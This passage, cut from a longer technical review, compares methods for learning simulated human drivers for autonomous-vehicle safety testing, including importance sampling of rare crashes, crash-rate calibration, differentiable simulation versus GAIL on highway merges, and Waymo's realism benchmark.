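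The ideal distribution contains only the dangerous runs, in their original proportions. Every run would have the same weight, equal to the probability being estimated, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build that distribution without already knowing the answer, so the cross-entropy method approaches it in steps:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current distribution, beginning with the original one, and simulate them.
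2. Rank them by smallest time to collision and keep the most dangerous share. O'Kelly and colleagues kept 1%, or 50 runs out of 5,000.
3. Weight these runs to correct for the current distribution, and shift the distribution toward their starting conditions and driver weights.
4. Repeat with the new distribution. The 1% cutoff becomes more dangerous each time, until it reaches the threshold of interest.
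5. Choose the best distribution found, draw a fresh set of runs from it, and compute the weighted estimate.

The first batch will probably contain no run below the final threshold, but ranking its runs always gives a worst 1%. Those runs show which direction to move in.

The researchers allowed the average of each driver weight to move by at most 0.01, mainly to keep the calculation stable and partly to keep the drivers realistic. The search learned to box in the tested car and to start the cars behind it about 20% faster. The changed driver weights also led to more lane changes and hard braking.

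### The estimates and the speed-ups

For the system without a camera, O'Kelly and colleagues ran 1.3 million plain simulations as a reference. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous events per million runs, with standard errors.

| Threshold | 1.3 million plain runs | 100,000 plain runs | 100,000 importance-sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
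| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Importance sampling helps most with the rarest events. At 0.14 seconds, plain sampling would need about 2.5 times as many runs to reach the same standard error, and at 0.20 seconds there is no gain. According to the paper, the method produces 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling and, combined with fast simulation, gives a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over driving on real roads.

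Those comparisons include only the final runs. In this experiment, the search took another 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at 0.14 seconds, half that of importance sampling. The search for the camera-based system was much shorter, with 20 rounds of 1,000 runs before 50,000 final runs. Importance sampling reduced that system's standard error at 0.22 seconds from 46 to 18 per million, which is an improvement even with the search runs included.

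A second concern is that the importance-sampled estimates are mostly lower than the plain ones. At 0.19 seconds, the gap in the table is about 2.5 standard errors. For the camera-based system, all four estimates were lower, and at 0.24 seconds importance sampling gave 190 per million against 432 for plain sampling. When the threshold moved from 0.24 to 0.25 seconds, the standard error jumped from 31 to 135 per million, probably because a few runs with very large weights crossed the threshold. If a set of runs happens to miss the heavily weighted ones, importance sampling gives an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small. The estimates at different thresholds come from the same runs, so several low estimates are weaker evidence of a problem than they would be if they were independent.

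### Errors that more sampling cannot remove

Suppose that in real traffic a system would have 10 dangerous encounters per million runs, six of which start when another driver brakes hard. If the learned drivers brake that hard a third as often as people do, the simulation produces only two of those six, plus the other four, for a total of six per million. Ten million plain runs would give 6 ± 0.8, and a good importance sampler would reach the same result with fewer runs. Both estimates would be precise but too low, and a better sampler wouldn't correct them. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) reports a variance 99% lower than that of cross-entropy sampling, but this too concerns only how precisely a given model's rare events are measured.

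The bias could also make a system look more dangerous than it is, if learned drivers swerve or drift into neighboring vehicles more often than people do. Earlier GAIL drivers braked hard too rarely and crashed too often, so even the direction of the error is hard to guess.

O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the crash probability is meaningful only insofar as the distribution of normal driving can be estimated, and they call learning that distribution "a highly nontrivial statistical task". They give little evidence that they succeeded, only a citation of the 2017 comparison by Kuefler and colleagues and a video of a learned driver next to recorded ones.

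The 2017 comparison doesn't transfer well to the 2018 study. It had one learned car among replayed ones, while the 2018 study has five learned cars that react to each other and to the tested car for up to 2 km. Moving from one learned car to several made single-agent policies much worse in the PS-GAIL tests. The two studies also used different policies, trained by different algorithms. Finally, the 2017 agreement was in averages over ordinary driving, whereas the smallest estimates in 2018 depend on about one run in 100,000.

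A direct check would have been to let a learned driver control the sixth car too and compare its crash rate with the human crash rate on the same road. The NGSIM recordings are far too short to estimate the human rate, but police records could provide it.

O'Kelly and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that the search finds dangerous situations even when the driver models are inaccurate. This is plausible, since an engineer can look at each situation and judge whether it could happen. The weights also rank the failures by likelihood, but that ranking again depends on the accuracy of the driver models.

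### NeuralNDE: traffic fitted to crash records

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, set out to compare simulated crashes with real ones. They built NeuralNDE, a simulation of a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded the vehicle paths, and police reports from 2016 to 2020 gave the types and severity of the crashes.

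A Transformer predicts where every vehicle will go next from the last two seconds of their movement. It is trained with both supervised learning and a discriminator that scores whole stretches of a vehicle's path. As in MGAIL, the discriminator's feedback reaches the policy through differentiable steps.

Without further correction, the simulated vehicles crashed far too often because the training data consist almost entirely of normal driving. Yan and colleagues added two components that act while the simulation runs. If the predicted movements would make two vehicles collide in the next 0.4 seconds, a second network normally corrects them to keep the vehicles apart. With a small probability, the simulator skips this correction and lets the crash happen.

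To set that probability, they started with a single value for all crashes, ran the simulation, multiplied the value by the ratio of the real crash rate to the simulated one, and repeated until the two rates matched. They then adjusted the value for each crash type. If the common value were 1%, and angle crashes made up 40% of simulated crashes but 60% of real ones, the probability for angle crashes would rise to 1% × 60/40 = 1.5%.

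In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometer, against 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ at the real roundabout. The researchers tuned the simulation to the real crash rate, so the agreement shows that the calibration worked, but not that the network learned how people crash. They fitted the crash types in the same way.

The near-misses are better evidence, because the calibration didn't target them. Yan and colleagues measured the distances between vehicles less than 10 m apart and the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. Both distributions were close to the recorded ones, as was the severity of the crashes.

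These checks matter because the number of crashes depends on how many dangerous errors drivers make and how often other drivers prevent those errors from causing a crash. Suppose people avoid 99% of potential crashes and simulated drivers avoid only 90%. To match the human crash rate, the calibration has to make dangerous errors ten times rarer. Software tested in that traffic would face a tenth of the errors it would meet on the road, even though the crash rate among the simulated humans is right. Comparing near-misses would reveal the problem, because the simulation would have too few.

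The 2018 estimates may also be unreliable because the GAIL drivers on I-80 had no correction like NeuralNDE's, which reduced the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude in Yan and colleagues' tests. Those tests used a different model on a roundabout, so the size of the error doesn't carry over to I-80. But they show that learned traffic can have realistic speeds and distances while its crash rate is off by a factor of hundreds or more.

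### Successors that add human error to the simulation

The same Michigan group has since extended the approach from one roundabout to a small town. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) again uses rule-based traffic, with IDM parameters fitted to recorded driving. Such rules produce no realistic crashes, so the researchers added driver errors. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, each simulated driver has a small probability at every step of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbors for a while, which can lead to a dangerous cut-in or a failure to yield, depending on the situation. An optimizer then scales each error's probability by a factor between 0.5 and 2 per round until the simulated crash types match the real ones.

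They also use importance sampling, but only on one vehicle at a time. At each critical moment, the method picks the car most likely to hit the tested one and makes its dangerous maneuvers more likely, while the others drive as usual. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TeraSim*, the group's open-source simulator, claim that this kind of sampling estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

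Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The simulated traffic crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in five years of Michigan records. Here too, the rates agree because of calibration. The simulated roads are those of Mcity, a closed test track with no natural crash rate. The researchers had no real data to check the simulated traffic density or speeds against, and they report no near-miss comparison like NeuralNDE's.

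In about 3,500 laps, Autoware.Universe crashed 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test gave it the true positions of the other vehicles, so this rate excludes any perception failures. The developers then fixed a fault, found in the test, that left the car stuck in a roundabout after another vehicle encroached slightly.

A 1,000-fold difference in crash rates would still be clear even if the simulated drivers made dangerous errors ten times too often. But if a commercial system's crash rate is close to that of human drivers, an error of even 30% in the traffic model could reverse the conclusion about which is safer. Liu and colleagues list simulating people realistically over long periods as an unsolved problem.

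## Adversarial and supervised training compared on highway merges (2025)

The 2017 GAIL driver beat the cloned ones, but it differed from them in training on rollouts, using a discriminator, and including a survival bonus in its reward. Bitzer and colleagues at Bosch trained one network in many ways on recordings of German highway merges, so some of these effects can be separated. Most of the improvement over cloning came from training on rollouts, which also works without a discriminator. Adding a discriminator brought a further, smaller gain.

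### The recordings, the network and the test

The exiD dataset contains 16 hours of drone recordings from seven highway entries and exits. A driver on an on-ramp has to find a gap before the lane ends, and drivers on the main road have to decide whether to make room, so vehicles interact more than on an open stretch. Bitzer and colleagues cut the recordings into 5,750 ten-second scenes and used 4,461 for training, 737 for choosing settings and 552 for testing. No recording appears in more than one set, but all seven locations appear in each, so the test covers new traffic at locations used in training.

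The driving policy is a graph neural network, which treats each vehicle as a node and connects it to the vehicles nearby. Each connection carries the distance between the two vehicles, their differences in speed and heading, their recent relative positions and the time to collision. Each node carries the vehicle's own motion and size and the lane boundaries around it. The network passes this information between connected vehicles in several rounds, then computes an action for each one. A car can therefore respond to a vehicle that is close to its neighbor but not to the car itself, which the PS-GAIL policy could not do.

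An action is a shift in position over the next half second, which the simulator adds to the vehicle's current position. The simulator has no model of steering or tires, so a car can slide sideways. But because each step is simple arithmetic, a training algorithm can calculate exactly how a small change in one action would alter every later position.

In the test the network drives every vehicle, about 26 per scene, after three recorded steps. Bitzer and colleagues report six measures:

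- the share of vehicles that hit another vehicle at least once
- the share of frames that a vehicle spends outside the highway lanes
- the average distance from the recorded position over five seconds
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and recorded histograms of speed, acceleration and number of lane changes (three measures)

Lower is better for all six metrics. The simulation runs at two steps per second, which is too slow to show whether the network jerks the steering back and forth ten times a second, as the 2017 policy did.

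### The training strategies

The open-loop strategies are forms of behavioral cloning (BC), in which the network starts only from recorded situations. Two versions output a probability distribution over actions, one a single bell curve (Gaussian) and the other a mixture of several, and training raises the probability of the recorded action. A third outputs a single action, and training reduces its squared distance from the recorded one, with an added loss term for the vehicle's heading.

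Closed-loop supervised training also compares the network with the recording, but only after the network has driven. Bitzer and colleagues call it differentiable simulation. It works as follows:

1. Start from a recorded moment and let the network drive to the end of the scene.
2. At every step, measure how far each vehicle is from its recorded position at that time.
3. Square these distances and add them up, with separate weights for errors along the road and across it, because sideways movements on a highway are much smaller.
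4. Trace the total back through all the simulated steps and adjust the network to reduce it.

Suppose the network steers 5 cm too far to the left at every step. Cloning counts a 5 cm error at each step, so the squared errors add up to 0.04 m² over 17 steps. In a rollout the errors accumulate, so the car is 5 cm off after one step and 85 cm off after 17, and the squared errors add up to about 4.5 m², roughly a hundred times as much. The first action also contributes to the error at all 17 positions, so training corrects it more strongly. Because the car is 85 cm off center by then, the network also gets practice in steering back.

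Closed-loop supervised training needs only the recorded position at each moment, whereas DAgger needed an expert who could say what to do in each new situation. This training has the same flaw as trajectory error used as a measure: it favors a car that aims midway between two choices people actually make, such as merging ahead of a truck or behind it.

The adversarial strategy is MGAIL, which O'Kelly and colleagues also used. Their version predicted the next situation with a learned network, while here the simulator computes it exactly. The discriminator has the same structure as the policy and scores each vehicle between 0 and 1 based on the situation alone, without the actions. Rollouts last the full ten seconds, so there is no survival bonus.

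Bitzer and colleagues always combined the adversarial loss with the cloning loss or with differentiable simulation. They also tried adding a collision penalty, which they call a reinforcement loss. It resembles the one in RAIL, but it reaches the policy through gradients instead of a reinforcement learning algorithm. Every closed-loop run started from a network already trained by cloning.

### Rollouts against cloning

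The table shows averages over five training runs, with all vehicles learning together. The divergences are in hundredths.

| Training | Collisions | Off road | Position error | Speed | Acceleration | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM with MOBIL | 0.80% | 0% | 5.31 m | 4.00 | 17.64 | 0.23 |
| BC, Gaussian | 2.67% | 6.42% | 2.22 m | 0.63 | 8.02 | 2.28 |
| BC, mixture | 3.10% | 7.05% | 3.42 m | 2.41 | 23.16 | 2.23 |
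| BC, single action | 3.10% | 4.36% | 4.15 m | 3.51 | 12.54 | 1.50 |
| Differentiable simulation | 0.51% | 0.68% | 1.25 m | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Differentiable simulation + collision penalty | 0.39% | 2.52% | 3.57 m | 3.24 | 2.50 | 0.66 |
| MGAIL + BC, Gaussian | 1.70% | 2.95% | 1.95 m | 0.42 | 1.82 | 0.60 |
| MGAIL + BC, mixture | 2.87% | 2.77% | 7.80 m | 9.34 | 18.55 | 0.19 |
| MGAIL + differentiable simulation, Gaussian | 0.39% | 0.59% | 0.93 m | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
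| The same + collision penalty | 0.17% | 2.28% | 1.47 m | 0.23 | 2.35 | 0.26 |

Differentiable simulation did better than its cloned counterpart on all six measures and cut the collision rate from 3.10% to 0.51%. MGAIL with a Gaussian output also beat the matching cloned network on all six. MGAIL with the mixture output had a slightly lower collision rate than the cloned mixture, but its position error was more than twice as large. The standard deviation of that error was 8.31 m, larger than the average, so one or two of the five runs probably did far worse than the others. The mixture result is the one exception to Bitzer and colleagues' conclusion that every closed-loop strategy did better than its open-loop counterpart.

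Even the good collision rates are far above those of human drivers. A rate of 0.39% with 26 vehicles per scene means about one two-car collision every 20 scenes, which is at most an hour and a half of driving. IDM, with a rate of 0.80%, crashed less than all the cloned networks and three of the nine closed-loop ones. But its movement was unrealistic, with a position error of 5.31 m and an implausible range of accelerations.

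Bitzer and colleagues also trained each closed-loop strategy with one learned car among replayed ones, then tested it with the network driving every car. The results were mostly worse, as they had been for single-agent GAIL in 2018. With differentiable simulation, collisions rose from 0.51% to 0.63% and the position error from 1.25 m to 1.69 m. The Gaussian version that combined all three losses worsened most, with collisions rising from 0.17% to 1.28%. The unstable MGAIL mixture instead improved, with its position error falling from 7.80 m to 2.16 m.

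### What the collision penalty cost

Adding the collision penalty to differentiable simulation lowered the collision rate from 0.51% to 0.39%, well within the variation between runs. The effect was clearer when training also included MGAIL. The penalty then lowered the rate from 0.39% to 0.17%, with standard deviations below 0.1 percentage points.

The penalty made most other measures worse. In the same Gaussian comparison, time off the road rose from 0.59% to 2.28%, the position error grew by more than half, and the acceleration divergence almost tripled. Time off the road may have risen because leaving the lanes is an easy way to avoid another car and no separate penalty discouraged it. RAIL penalized both crashes and road departures, and reduced both.

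Bitzer and colleagues conclude that combining strategies can lower collisions while maintaining realism. This holds for MGAIL with differentiable simulation, which beat differentiable simulation alone on every measure. The conclusion overstates the results for the version that also adds the penalty. That version had the fewest collisions and was much more realistic than differentiable simulation with the penalty, but differentiable simulation alone stayed closer to the recordings on everything except lane changes.

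### Rollouts or the discriminator?

Differentiable simulation outperformed the Gaussian version of MGAIL with cloning on all six measures. Position error favors differentiable simulation, which is trained to minimize almost the same quantity. The speed and acceleration histograms don't have that problem, since discriminators are trained to match distributions, and differentiable simulation matched them better too. Bitzer and colleagues caution that the result may depend on how well they tuned MGAIL, and that merging may offer drivers too few distinct choices to put a deterministic policy at much of a disadvantage.

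The comparison is also uneven, because MGAIL's partner was an open-loop loss. Combining the discriminator with differentiable simulation is a better test of what it adds:

| | No discriminator | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on recorded situations | 3.10% collisions, 4.15 m | not tested |
| Trained on rollouts | 0.51% collisions, 1.25 m | 0.39% collisions, 0.93 m |

Training on rollouts lowered the collision rate by 2.59 percentage points and the position error by 2.90 m. Adding the discriminator lowered them by a further 0.12 points and 0.32 m. Compared with the Gaussian network, the best of the cloned ones, training on rollouts still lowered the collision rate by 2.16 points and the position error by 0.97 m. The discriminator reduced the position error that remained after rollout training by a quarter and the remaining speed divergence by more than half.

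The estimate of the discriminator's contribution is less certain than the estimate for rollouts. In the bottom row, the left network outputs a single action, while the right one outputs a Gaussian distribution. The MGAIL runs also started from a better cloned network, which could account for some of the 0.32 m. A fair control would train the Gaussian network with differentiable simulation alone, from the same starting point.

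The comparison does not include a discriminator that judges single steps the policy takes from recorded situations, without any rollout. Comparing that setup with cloning would show what a discriminator can do alone. A purely adversarial run in closed loop would show whether adversarial training needs a supervised loss. Bitzer and colleagues think that the supervised signal stabilizes adversarial training, and the variation between runs supports this. With a mixture output, the standard deviation of the position error was 8.31 m when adversarial training was combined with cloning and 0.18 m when it was combined with differentiable simulation.

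MGAIL therefore reproduced the direction of the 2017 finding, beating the cloned network it started from on real highway traffic without a survival bonus. But a supervised method that, like MGAIL, trained on rollouts beat cloning by a larger margin, so GAIL's lead in 2017 is weak evidence for the discriminator in particular. The 2025 experiment doesn't show how much of that earlier lead came from the discriminator and how much from training on rollouts, because the 2017 policy was a different network trained with TRPO among replayed cars.

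### Other comparisons on highway data

Closed-loop supervised training doesn't require a differentiable simulator. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, used ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for staying close to the recorded driver:

r = 0.7 × exp(−δ / 3κ) + 0.3 × exp(−Δv / 4)

Here δ is the distance from the recorded position, κ is how far the recorded car moved in that step, and Δv is the difference in speed. At 25 m/s and ten steps per second, κ is 2.5 m, so a car that is 1 m out of place and 1 m/s too slow earns 0.85 out of 1.

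The researchers trained the same network in four ways in a simple highway simulator. One was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method similar to GAIL that also learns its reward through a discriminator. The table gives the share of test drives that ended in a crash or off the road, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Training | Drives that ended early |
|---|---|
| BC | 48.7% ± 21.5 |
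| BC alternating with reinforcement learning | 20.0% ± 17.4 |
| AIRL | 9.3% ± 2.9 |
| Distance reward | 7.3% ± 3.6 |

AIRL and the distance reward performed about equally well, although AIRL took three times as many training steps. The demonstrator was IDM, so each method only had to copy a rule, which is easier than copying people. On nuPlan's recordings of human driving in cities, AIRL did much worse than the distance reward. In reactive traffic, the distance reward scored 87 out of 100, AIRL 59 and cloning 32. In replayed traffic, AIRL scored slightly below cloning, even though Canevaro and colleagues had added two techniques to stabilize it.

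Like the 2017 reward, the distance reward includes a survival bonus. When Canevaro and colleagues stopped ending episodes at collisions, the nuPlan score in reactive traffic fell from 87 to 79. Most of the advantage over cloning remained, so the bonus accounts for only part of that advantage.

Canevaro and colleagues argue that such a reward makes sense only among replayed vehicles, because once the others react, the recorded path may no longer be a good one. Bitzer and colleagues used such a reward while all the vehicles learned together, and their network did better that way. Both can be right if every vehicle stays within about a meter of its recorded path, since the paths then still fit together. This becomes unlikely over drives much longer than ten seconds.

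Cloning does better at predicting a person's next action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) includes a highway task with five possible actions. In one training run, the cloned policy's most likely action matched the human's 79% of the time, compared with 61% for GAIL. The gap in average log-likelihood was much larger. It corresponds to a typical probability of 54% for the human's choice under cloning and 0.3% under GAIL, so GAIL must have assigned near-zero probability to some of the actions people took. In simulated driving the difference mostly disappeared, and both policies' crash rates differed from the human rate by about 26 to 27 percentage points.

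Cloning has also improved since 2017. *Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested several cloned policies on the NGSIM roads, among IDM cars that could react to them. On US-101, a network trained with squared error crashed in 0.8% of runs, and the paper's own method, which generates actions by diffusion, crashed in 0.2%. On I-80 the rates were 8.8% and 3.0%. The reactive traffic probably explains part of the difference from 2017. The experiment did not include an adversarial policy.

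Other researchers still find that cloned drivers often fail. In *HAD-Gen* (2025), three cloning-based policies succeeded in about 30% of highway scenarios, while the best policy from the paper's method reached its goal in 91%. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), Jiang, Kulic and colleagues trained three cloned drivers on highD. The cloned drivers crashed in 45% to 63% of cases, while rule-based drivers almost never crashed.

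Yet one of those cloned drivers had the most realistic histograms of speed, acceleration, gap and relative speed, with an average KL divergence of 0.03 against 0.31 for IDM. Two drivers that accelerated and steered at random also did far better than IDM, scoring 0.05 and 0.06, but they crashed in more than 90% of cases. The static Gaussian's good results in 2017 were misleading in the same way. Good histograms in the exiD comparison are therefore weak evidence of realistic driving unless the position error and collision rate are also low, as they were for MGAIL with differentiable simulation.

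A low collision rate also doesn't prove that a model imitates human drivers. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) trained a driver entirely in synthetic traffic among copies of itself, with hand-written rewards and no human examples. In 512 exiD scenes it hit another vehicle 0.7% of the time, about as often as IDM did in Bitzer and colleagues' test. Its average position error over five seconds was 2.44 m, more than twice that of MGAIL with differentiable simulation, even though each vehicle received a goal position. The scenes and simulators differ, so the comparison is rough.

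## City streets with up to 128 road users (2025)

In cities, a driver model must also handle crossing traffic, cyclists, pedestrians and traffic lights. Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, publishes recordings of such scenes with up to 128 road users each. When Guo and colleagues applied PS-GAIL's discriminator to these scenes, it made a cloned policy worse. In *DecompGAIL*, they traced the failure to the discriminator's input. Their revised discriminator slightly improved the cloned policy on Waymo's public benchmark, most clearly by reducing collisions.

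### Why straight lanes are an easy test

On a straight highway all the cars move in the same direction, and the one ahead usually matters most. Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues argue in *Learning Human-like Driving Policies from Real Interactive Driving Scenes* that such traffic leaves out most of what makes driving difficult. At a roundabout or a busy intersection, a small error in position can cause a crash. A policy learning by trial and error also quickly leaves the road there, and then learns little.

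Hand-written rules also have trouble, because IDM needs a car to follow and on a roundabout it isn't obvious which car that is. *SHAIL* (Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues, 2022) chose the closest vehicle within 2 m of the planned path whose heading differed by less than 30 degrees. A car entering from the side usually fails the heading test, so IDM doesn't react to it until it has turned into the lane. The IDM driver in *SHAIL* crashed in about a third of its drives.

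Koeberle and colleagues trained a policy to drive one car among replayed cars on three roads, a German merge, a German roundabout and a US intersection. Each road had 1,200 training scenes and 128 new 15-second test scenes. At every step, the policy chose how far to move along a planned route and how far to shift sideways from it. The table gives the share of test scenes with a collision and the car's average distance from the recorded driver.

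| Training | Merge | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 75%, 14.3 m | 79%, 14.2 m | 46.5%, 11.5 m |
| GAIL | 30%, 6.7 m | 41%, 6.0 m | 28%, 7.2 m |
| GAIL + collision penalty and speed bonus | 10%, 7.5 m | 37%, 5.1 m | 26%, 7.3 m |
| The same + information bottleneck | 10%, 5.3 m | 31%, 5.0 m | 25%, 6.5 m |

GAIL beat behavioral cloning on every road, but it still crashed in more than a quarter of the scenes. Some of those crashes happened because the other cars were replayed from recordings and couldn't react. The information bottleneck limits how much of each situation the discriminator can use. Without it, the discriminator learns to recognize the policy's driving so quickly that it gives nearly all of it the same low score, which doesn't show the policy which actions were better. The intersection had the largest remaining position error, which Koeberle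 and colleagues attribute to its many lanes, junctions and starting points.

Koeberle and colleagues trained a separate policy for each road, so their results show that adversarial training works on several road shapes but not that a single policy can handle them all. Jamgochian and colleagues ran a milder test of transfer, using new recordings of the same US roundabout. Their GAIL car controlled only its acceleration along a recorded path. It finished 68% of drives without a collision when trained and tested on one recording, and 52% when trained on four recordings and tested on a fifth. IDM, which was not trained, also fell from 66% to 56%, so the fifth recording was probably harder. If so, the change of vehicles accounts for less than half of GAIL's drop.

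In their 2023 review, Chen and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the fact that GAIL produces a policy, not a reward function that could train a new policy on a new road. GAIL's discriminator is a poor substitute for a reward function because, after successful training, it scores everything near one half. Another way to handle new roads is to train on so many that few situations are unfamiliar, which Waymo's recordings make possible.

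### How the realism score works

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) set up the benchmark on a dataset with 486,995 training, 44,097 validation and 44,920 test scenes. A model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement, then simulates every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian for eight seconds at ten steps per second. It repeats this simulation 32 times for each scene.

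The recordings contain only one future per scene, so nobody can compare the simulated futures with the full range of things people might have done. The benchmark instead measures how probable the recorded future is according to the simulated ones:

1. For each road user, sort the values of a feature, such as speed, from the 32 rollouts into a histogram.
2. Look up the share of the histogram that lies in the bin of the recorded value. This share is the likelihood.
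3. Average the logarithms of the likelihoods over time and convert the result back.
4. Take a weighted average over all the features. This is the realism score.

According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the 2025 version has ten features. Four describe motion (linear and angular speed and acceleration), three describe interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision), and three relate to the map (leaving the road, distance to the road edge and running a red light).

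Even a perfect model would score below 1. For motion features, the histogram pools all the time steps, so a car that brakes a second later than the recorded one loses little. But if a recorded car spends half of the eight seconds in one speed bin and half in another, 32 exact copies of the recording produce a likelihood of only 0.5. On the 2023 version, Montali and colleagues got 0.722 by submitting the recordings themselves. A model that kept every road user at constant velocity got 0.287, and the best learned model got 0.645. Waymo has since changed several features, so 2025 scores are not comparable with these.

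Collision likelihood has only two bins, since a road user either touches something during a rollout or doesn't. If a simulated cyclist collides in 4 of 32 rollouts and the recorded cyclist did not collide, the likelihood is 28/32, or 0.875. If the recorded cyclist did collide, it is 4/32, or 0.125, so a model that never crashes can lose points when the recording contains a collision. Recorded collisions are rare, so the measure is roughly the share of collision-free rollouts per road user. A collision rate per scene would look much worse, because if each of 50 road users had a 2% chance of colliding, one per scene would be in a collision on average.

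The benchmark also doesn't measure how simulated traffic reacts to unfamiliar driving software, which matters for safety testing. Entrants simulate both the self-driving car and the traffic around it, though with separate policies. Learned drivers in earlier experiments crashed much more often among unfamiliar neighbors. Montali and colleagues suggest evaluating entries against self-driving policies that the entrants have not seen.

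### The cloned starting policy

Guo and colleagues started from SMART, a Transformer that predicts movements somewhat as a language model predicts words. Its vocabulary is a fixed set of half-second movements. For each road user, it predicts the probability of every possible next movement from the map and the past movements of everyone nearby. It uses the same network for all road users.

They first trained SMART by cloning for 32 passes through the training data, which took about 44 hours on eight GPUs. Two passes of adversarial fine-tuning took another 10 hours. Each adversarial pass took about 3.6 times as long as a cloning pass because the policy has to drive in the simulator, so they started from a cloned network.

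Montali and colleagues had already seen covariate shift on this benchmark. One of their models, trained only on recorded situations, drove worse when it reacted more often to its own earlier output. It scored 0.575 when it updated its plan twice a second and 0.338 when it did so ten times a second. The winner of the 2023 challenge was the only entry to use closed-loop training.

### Good drivers with bad neighbors

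To apply PS-GAIL, Guo and colleagues gave the discriminator the same kind of network as the policy, but with a single score as output. For each car, the discriminator takes in the map and the recent movements of the car and all its neighbors.

A collision between two learned cars can lower the reward of an ego vehicle that is driving normally two lanes away. Guo and colleagues call this "irrelevant interaction misguidance". Recorded traffic contains almost no collisions, so the discriminator can easily classify the scene as simulated, and it gives the ego vehicle a low score. With the reward formula from 2017, a fall in the score from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the ego vehicle's reward from 0.69 to 0.105.

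These random drops would average out over enough rollouts, because the distant crash happens about as often whichever action the ego vehicle takes. But each update uses a limited number of rollouts, so the drops can hide the much smaller effect of the ego vehicle's own steering and braking.

To show where the noise comes from, the paper splits the discriminator's signal into four terms:

D = φ₁(ego, map) + Σ φ₂(ego, neighbor) + φ₃(neighbors, map) + φ₄(ego, neighbors, map)

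- φ₁ measures how well the ego vehicle's path fits the road.
- φ₂ measures how plausibly the ego vehicle moves relative to one neighbor, and the sum runs over all neighbors.
- φ₃ covers how the neighbors move relative to the road and to each other.
- φ₄ covers patterns that involve the ego vehicle, several neighbors and the map together.

The split is mainly useful for showing how φ₃ grows; the network doesn't compute these terms separately. With 5 neighbors, 5 pairs include the ego vehicle and 10 don't. With 10 neighbors the numbers are 10 and 45, and with 60 they are 60 and 1,770. In a crowded scene, nearly all the pairs the discriminator can evaluate have little to do with the car whose reward it sets.

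### Scoring the car against the map and each neighbor

DecompGAIL keeps φ₁ and φ₂ and removes the other two terms by withholding the inputs they need. One part of the discriminator sees the ego vehicle's path and the map, and returns a score S. Another sees the paths of the ego vehicle and one neighbor, plus their relative position, and returns a score I for that pair. The ego vehicle's reward is

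r = −log(1 − S) − Σ w × log(1 − I)

The weight w falls with the distance d in meters to the neighbor, as w = 10 × exp(−d / 2.5). A neighbor 5 m away has a weight of 1.35, one at 10 m has 0.18, and one at 20 m has 0.003. In practice, the reward depends on the few closest road users.

Every term in this formula is positive, so at equal realism a car gets more reward when others are close to it. With I at 0.5, a neighbor adds 0.94 to the reward at each step if it is 5 m away and 0.13 if it is 10 m away. As with the survival bonus of 2017, the discriminator has to counteract this incentive by lowering its scores when cars bunch up. The experiments don't test this side effect, but the higher collision likelihood after training suggests that it is not severe.

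To train the policy, Guo and colleagues add the neighbors' rewards to each car's own reward r, with weights that fall from 1 at zero distance to 0.14 at 5 m. Otherwise, a car could look more realistic at its neighbors' expense, for example by holding its speed and forcing another car to brake. This "social reward" brings back some of the removed noise, because a neighbor's low reward for hitting a third car also lowers the ego vehicle's reward. The steep weights keep this effect mostly to nearby neighbors. When Guo and colleagues made the weights nearly uniform, realism fell slightly.

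The policy update uses PPO and a cloning loss that keeps the policy close to recorded behavior. Each round collects new rollouts, then updates the discriminator and the policy once.

Removing φ₄ makes some failures to yield harder to penalize. Whether a driver should go first at a junction depends on the other car and the road layout together, but the pair score leaves out the map and the map score leaves out the other car. A driver who fails to yield without causing a near-miss may therefore score well on both. The cloned network processes all this information together and may have learned to yield, but the adversarial reward does little to reinforce that. The realism score wouldn't reveal the problem either, because red lights are the only traffic rule it covers.

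### Testing the diagnosis

Guo and colleagues compared the discriminators of PS-GAIL and DecompGAIL during training. They gave PS-GAIL the 5 nearest neighbors, the 10 nearest, or all of them within 60 m. With more neighbors, its scores for the policy's driving became lower and more variable. DecompGAIL used all neighbors within 60 m, and its scores stayed near 0.5 with little variation while its realism rose steadily.

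The next table shows the effect on 880 validation scenes.

| Training after cloning | Realism score | Collision likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7836 | 0.9667 |
| PS-GAIL | 0.7674 | 0.9494 |
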